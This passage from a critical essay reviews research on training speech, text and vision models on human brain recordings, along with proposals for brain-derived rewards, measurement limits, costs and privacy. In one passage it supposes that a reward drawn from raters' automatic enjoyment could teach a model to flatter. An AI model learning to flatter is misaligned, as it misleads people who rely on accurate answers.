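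The scoring method may also exaggerate the benefits of brain-tuning. For every task except transcription, Moussa and colleagues trained simple classifiers on each of a model's layers and averaged the results. Moussa and Toneva (2025), in *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain*, later looked at the layers separately. In the original models, the ability to identify speech sounds peaks in the upper-middle layers and drops in the last ones. Brain-tuning removes this drop. Part of the average gain therefore comes from improving the last layers, which a developer could avoid using. The brain-tuned models were no better than the originals at recognising single words. These classifiers are also probes, so they show what information a model contains, not whether the model uses it.

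The gains also shrank as the speech models grew, when the amount of brain data stayed the same. A brain-tuned HuBERT came close to an ordinary HuBERT more than three times its size, but anyone who wants that performance can use the larger model. All these models are tiny by current standards, so the trend is discouraging for general-purpose AI. But more recordings increased the gains, and large models may need more of them.

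### Text models, pictures and sitcoms

If brain-tuning mostly gives speech models an understanding of language that text models already have, text models are a harder test of the method. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) brain-tuned small versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama, using brain recordings of people reading. The brain-tuned models did better than control models in every area of language tested, and better than the original models mainly in grammar and meaning.

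In their main experiment, they instead trained models to keep predicting words well while making their features as useless as possible for predicting brain activity. For comparison, they trained other models in the same way on shuffled recordings. Across more than 200 language tests, the models that had lost their brain alignment did worse. The effect was clear for BERT and Llama but not for GPT-2, where it narrowly missed statistical significance on one dataset and was inconsistent on the other.

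Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment is necessary for competence in language. But brains respond to grammar and meaning, so removing whatever predicts brain activity will also remove information about grammar and meaning. Shuffled recordings don't control for this because they have no connection to the text, so the model has nothing relevant to remove. A better control would train a model to be bad at predicting another language model's features. If that reduced competence as much, the experiment would show only that language models need information about language.

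Researchers had tried training on brain data in computer vision years earlier. Donoso points to studies from 2017 and 2018 in which Spampinato and colleagues used EEG and Fong and colleagues used fMRI to guide object-recognition models. Mineault and colleagues cite four studies as evidence that training on neural data can make models more robust to adversarial inputs, which someone has altered slightly to cause mistakes. Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained vision models on fMRI responses that another model had generated, which made the data practically free. Cheap behavioural data can also improve robustness, as when the vision models that Muttenthaler and colleagues trained on odd-one-out choices got better at classifying photographs that such models often misclassify.

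*The One Where They Brain-Tune for Social Cognition* (2025) is the work closest to the abilities on the dark-matter list. Policzer, Braunstein and Toneva tuned a small model that processes video and sound together to predict activity in the superior temporal sulcus, a brain region that responds to social interaction. The recordings came from six people watching the first three seasons of the sitcom *Friends*. The tuned models got better at detecting sarcasm in sitcom clips, even when clips from *Friends* were excluded. Further training on the episodes without brain data didn't explain the improvement. The models did not improve at judging emotions or sentiment in YouTube videos of people talking to the camera.

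So the benefit may be limited to sitcoms. Policzer and colleagues also had no control that used another model's features, which had accounted for much of the gain in speech. Their significance test compares six brain-tuned models with a single copy of each baseline, so it allows for differences between the six viewers but not for the possibility that a baseline scored low by chance. Still, this is the only result here in which recordings from a region involved in social thinking improved a social skill, and it would be worth repeating with a larger model and stricter controls.

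### Rewards and reasoning steps from the brain

All these studies recorded people who were listening, reading or watching. Donoso wants recordings of people judging and reasoning, and suggests two ways to train on them. The paper gives equations but no experiments.

"Reinforcement learning from human brain" would add a signal from the brain regions that respond to value to the usual reward from people's ratings:

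objective = reward from ratings + α × brain signal − β × change from the original model

The last term stops the model from drifting too far from the original during training, and α sets how much the brain signal counts. Suppose answer A gets a reward of 0.8 from ratings and produces a brain signal of 0.2, while answer B gets 0.6 and 0.9. If α is 0.5 and both answers are equally close to what the original model would write, B scores higher, at 1.05 to A's 0.9, although the raters preferred A.

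That could be an improvement if people fail to express what they value. Donoso sees an advantage in some of these signals being automatic. But a careful rater may be trying to overrule an automatic reaction. Someone can enjoy a flattering answer and still mark it down for being wrong, and a reward based on the enjoyment would teach the model to flatter. Donoso also suggests giving more weight to ratings accompanied by signs of confidence. That seems safer, because the ratings would still determine which answer is better.

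"Chain of thought from human brain" would apply a similar idea to each step of reasoning. A person considers a possible next step while the equipment looks for signs that they find the current approach unreliable, and those signs reduce the step's reward:

objective = reward for the step − γ × sign of unreliability − β × change from the original model

If every possible next step produced a strong sign of unreliability, the model could learn to go back and try something else. This would address the weak self-monitoring that Mineault and colleagues complain about. But, as Donoso acknowledges, people may work on a hard problem for days, while a scanning session is short. Findings from short puzzles may not apply to long projects.

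Both methods also need a second network that predicts the brain signal, because a model in training produces far more answers than people could read in a scanner. The model would then be learning to score well on predicted brain signals rather than recorded ones. Researchers have taken a few steps in this direction, such as using EEG signals of error and reward to guide robots. Donoso also cites Zhang and colleagues (2026), who used EEG to fit image generation to people's preferences. None of this work tests whether brain signals improve a chatbot's judgement or reasoning.

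### Does a recording measure the hidden variable?

Mineault and colleagues write that neural data would reduce the need to infer X, the brain activity behind behaviour, by "measuring it directly". Real recordings are far from perfect, and even a perfect recording of X would not contain a number for doubt, so the researcher would still have to infer doubt from the activity, as a psychologist infers it from a slow response.

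Noise is the most obvious problem. In the dataset that Vaidya and colleagues used, listeners heard the test story ten times but most training stories only once. Suppose that, during one hearing, the story accounts for a fifth of the variance in a voxel's signal and the rest is noise. Averaging ten hearings cuts the noise variance to a tenth, so the story accounts for 71% of the variance in the average (0.2 / 0.28). For a training story heard once, four-fifths of the variance in the target is noise.

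Some of that "noise" may be what the dark-matter proposal is meant to capture. Researchers estimate how reliable a voxel is by checking whether it responds the same way each time, or the same way in different people, and they discard voxels that don't. If a listener gets bored at the fifth hearing, or distrusts a narrator whom others believe, the resulting change in response counts as noise. Policzer and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats biological signals that vary between people as noise. They also relaxed their threshold because a stricter one would have left one viewer with no usable voxels in the social region.

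The training method has a similar limitation. A speech model receives only the audio, so the best it can do is predict the average response. If half of all listeners doubt the narrator and half don't, the best prediction falls between the two groups' responses. Brain-tuning in this form can teach a model how listeners usually respond to a passage, but not what a particular listener privately thought. To infer private states, researchers would need tasks in which people respond differently to the same material, and a model that also learns which person gave which response.

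Then there is the step from activity to meaning. The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack warned in 2006 against concluding that someone is engaged in a mental process just because a region associated with it is active. Most regions take part in several processes, so the conclusion is only as good as the region is selective. Suppose a region is active 80% of the time when people are judging value and 30% of the time when they aren't, and that they are judging value in a fifth of the recording. By Bayes' rule, the chance that they are judging value when the region is active is only 40%:

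(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.4

If the region were active only 5% of the rest of the time, the chance would be 80%.

Donoso mentions Poldrack's objection but considers such inferences valid if researchers test how well they predict. The paper's survey of the brain shows how hard this will be. It links the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, one of the main proposed sources of reward signals, to the value of objects, the value of a chosen action, the value of the current rule and confidence in that rule. It links the ventral striatum, another proposed source, to expected reward, effort, novelty-seeking and the confirmation of a new rule. More activity in either region while someone reads a chatbot's answer could mean that they like the answer, that it surprised them or that it confirmed a guess.

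Donoso proposes recording many regions at once and using some of them to correct for things like novelty and effort. This should help, since a pattern across regions can be more specific than activity in one. The result still needs the same checks as fitted cognitive variables. A brain measure of doubt should also predict something that measures that are easier to collect miss, such as which answers people later change, after allowing for their stated confidence and response time. A signal that passed these tests could reasonably be called a measure of doubt, whatever region it came from.

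### Five hundred hours

Mineault and colleagues based their 500-hour milestone on three earlier datasets, but two of them, from the Allen Institute and the International Brain Laboratory, consist of recordings from mice. Existing human datasets are not much smaller than the milestone. Scans of six people watching the first three seasons of *Friends* come to about 28 hours per viewer, or roughly 170 hours in total, a third of the milestone. Training on these scans improved one of the social skills that Policzer and colleagues tested. Because the viewers were only watching television, recordings of people planning or changing strategy might be more useful per hour. Mineault and colleagues suggest recording people as they play games such as chess or Diplomacy, which many people enjoy for long periods. Other players can provide ordinary behavioural data, so researchers could see what the brain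 recordings add.

A scaling law would show how much improvement to expect from a given amount of data. Nobody has one for training AI on brain recordings, but there are hints of one for predicting brain activity. Vaidya and colleagues found that ECoG prediction improved with the logarithm of the number of fMRI stories, so each doubling of the data adds the same improvement. If going from 10 hours to 20 adds one unit, gaining five units would take 320 hours in total, and ten units would take 10,240. Performance on other tasks may follow a different curve. An experiment with 500 hours would be much more informative if researchers trained on 60, 125, 250 and 500 hours, used models of several sizes, and included a control tuned on a language model's features.

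Scanning costs far more than computing at this scale. Vattikonda and colleagues tuned each model in about two hours on one graphics processor. If a scanner costs $600 an hour, 500 hours would cost $300,000 and 10,240 hours about $6 million, before paying staff and volunteers. A large AI company could easily afford either, so the main obstacle is doubt about whether the data would help. Donoso suggests using brain data only where it costs less than behavioural data or where behaviour can't reveal the same information. Adding EEG headsets to rating sessions that a company already runs would cost relatively little, though EEG is poor at detecting activity in the deep brain regions that respond to reward.

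Generated brain data costs less still. Donoso suggests starting early experiments with a 2026 model by d'Ascoli and colleagues that predicts brain responses to pictures, sound and language. Such a model can supply unlimited responses, but it calculates them from the text or video itself, so they contain nothing new about what a person thought. They can still make learning easier, as any privileged information might.

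### Privacy and consent

Brain activity is unusually personal data because people have much less control over how their brains react than over what they write. Patterns of activity also differ enough between people that removing names may not make a recording anonymous. Donoso argues for stronger consent procedures and clear rules on who owns the data. Most volunteers in existing datasets agreed to scientific or medical research, and they may feel differently about training commercial AI.

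Researchers have not settled whether a brain-tuned model counts as brain data. Policzer and colleagues withheld their models' weights to protect privacy, since the weights derive from the viewers' recordings, but Moussa and Toneva published theirs. It's unclear how much anyone could learn about a volunteer from the weights, and this may depend on whether the model was trained on one person or many. If a volunteer changes their mind, a laboratory can delete the recording but can't recall copies of a model that other people have downloaded.

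Brain-derived rewards would raise these questions in the workplace. Donoso proposes recording raters' heart rate, skin conductance and facial muscle activity alongside their brain activity, to detect stress, attention and effort. People who rate answers for a living may find it hard to refuse to be recorded. Their employer could also learn how tired or bored they were from the recordings used to measure how much they liked an answer.
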